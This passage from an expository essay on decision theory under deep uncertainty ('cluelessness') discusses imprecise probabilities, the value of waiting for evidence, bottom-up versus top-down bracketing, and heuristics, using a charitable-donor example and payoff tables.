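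Using a set does not remove all the arbitrariness. If the donor's range for the nets were 0.37 to 0.8 instead of 0.3 to 0.8, the wish would be the better choice under every function. The donor might try to average over the range, but Kollin and colleagues doubt that someone who finds a precise probability arbitrary can give precise weights to many probabilities. A best guess is easier to defend when the range comes from an unfinished calculation, because the calculation has a correct answer. An estimate that is right slightly more often than not is then better than a coin toss, provided mistakes in both directions are equally bad. This defence is much weaker when the evidence itself supports no particular figure.

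Waiting is attractive if it will bring evidence that further thought cannot. Suppose scientists will establish the probability of depletion within a year, and the delay lowers utility by 1. If they find that the probability is 0.3, the donor buys nets and ends up with 14, which is 8 more than from granting the wish now and 1 less than from buying nets now. If it is 0.8, the donor grants the wish and ends up with 5, which is 1 less than from granting it now and 65 more than from buying nets now. Even here, maximality does not require the donor to wait, because each immediate choice is better than waiting under some function. But waiting never lowers utility by more than 1 compared with either immediate choice, and it can prevent a much larger loss.

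Thorstad and Mogensen point out that gathering evidence itself has unknown long-run effects, so it cannot be a general solution to cluelessness. It also takes effort. They think a donor with a billion dollars should investigate thoroughly, a donor with five hundred dollars should hand the decision to a better-equipped organisation if possible, and a person wondering whether to get out of bed should not investigate at all.

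### Setting aside what the agent cannot compare

Many people would buy the nets because 10 is more than 1 and nobody knows how either gift will affect the distant future. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and develop two versions of it. In the bottom-up version, the agent leaves out each person for whom it cannot tell which action is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else, which favours the nets. But this version can go badly wrong, as in the following case, where the probability of some event could be anything from 0 to 1.

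| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, event occurs | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, event does not occur | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, event occurs | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, event does not occur | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agent cannot tell which action is better for person 2 or for person 3, so it leaves both out and chooses A because A is better for person 1. But B is better by 9 in total whatever happens. The choice also depends on how the agent groups people. If it counted persons 2 and 3 as one household, it would find that the household gets 10 from A and 20 from B for certain, and it would choose B.

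In the top-down version, the agent looks for the largest groups of people for whom it can compare the actions, and follows those groups if they agree. Here the largest group is all three people, so it chooses B. In the donation case the largest group is the two children, so it still buys the nets. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it never overrules a comparison that is already settled by the full set of effects. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) instead defends the bottom-up version as a response centred on individual people.

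Both versions can produce cycles, because the agent may leave out different people in different comparisons. In one example, person 1 gets 2 from A, 1 from B and 0 from C. For person 2, C is better than A by at least 8, but the agent can't compare B with either. A then beats B and B beats C because the agent leaves out person 2, but C beats A because that comparison includes both people. To prevent an agent from making a series of trades around such a cycle that leaves it worse off, Kollin and colleagues first apply Rabinowicz's test to whole plans, using all the effects, and bracket only among the plans that pass. They suspect that their rule may still undervalue information that would make more effects comparable.

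Some philosophers object that an effect is not zero just because the agent cannot compare it. The donor who brackets the future has no evidence that D is positive, and the future may matter far more than either child. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes the disputed claim that an effect of unknown direction still counts as a reason. Their reply is reasonable if bracketing is a rule for choosing when expected utility does not settle the choice. It would not support the claim that the nets have the higher expected utility.

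### Rules of thumb for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen would ask which way of deciding works well, rather than which act is best. They recommend heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. A heuristic saves effort and can be more accurate than a fuller calculation. A car's make and design help predict how long it will last, but adding the driver's weight to the statistical model will probably make its predictions worse. An agent may do better to drop a very noisy term for the same reason.

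*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions whether heuristics that work on a local scale also work for the distant future. We can check a prediction about a car when it breaks down, but nobody can check how getting up early affected the world a thousand years later. A heuristic's track record therefore covers only observed effects. An agent that trusts the heuristic for everyday choices either assumes that the remaining effects favor neither option or sets them aside, so it needs the argument from symmetry or something like bracketing to justify doing so.
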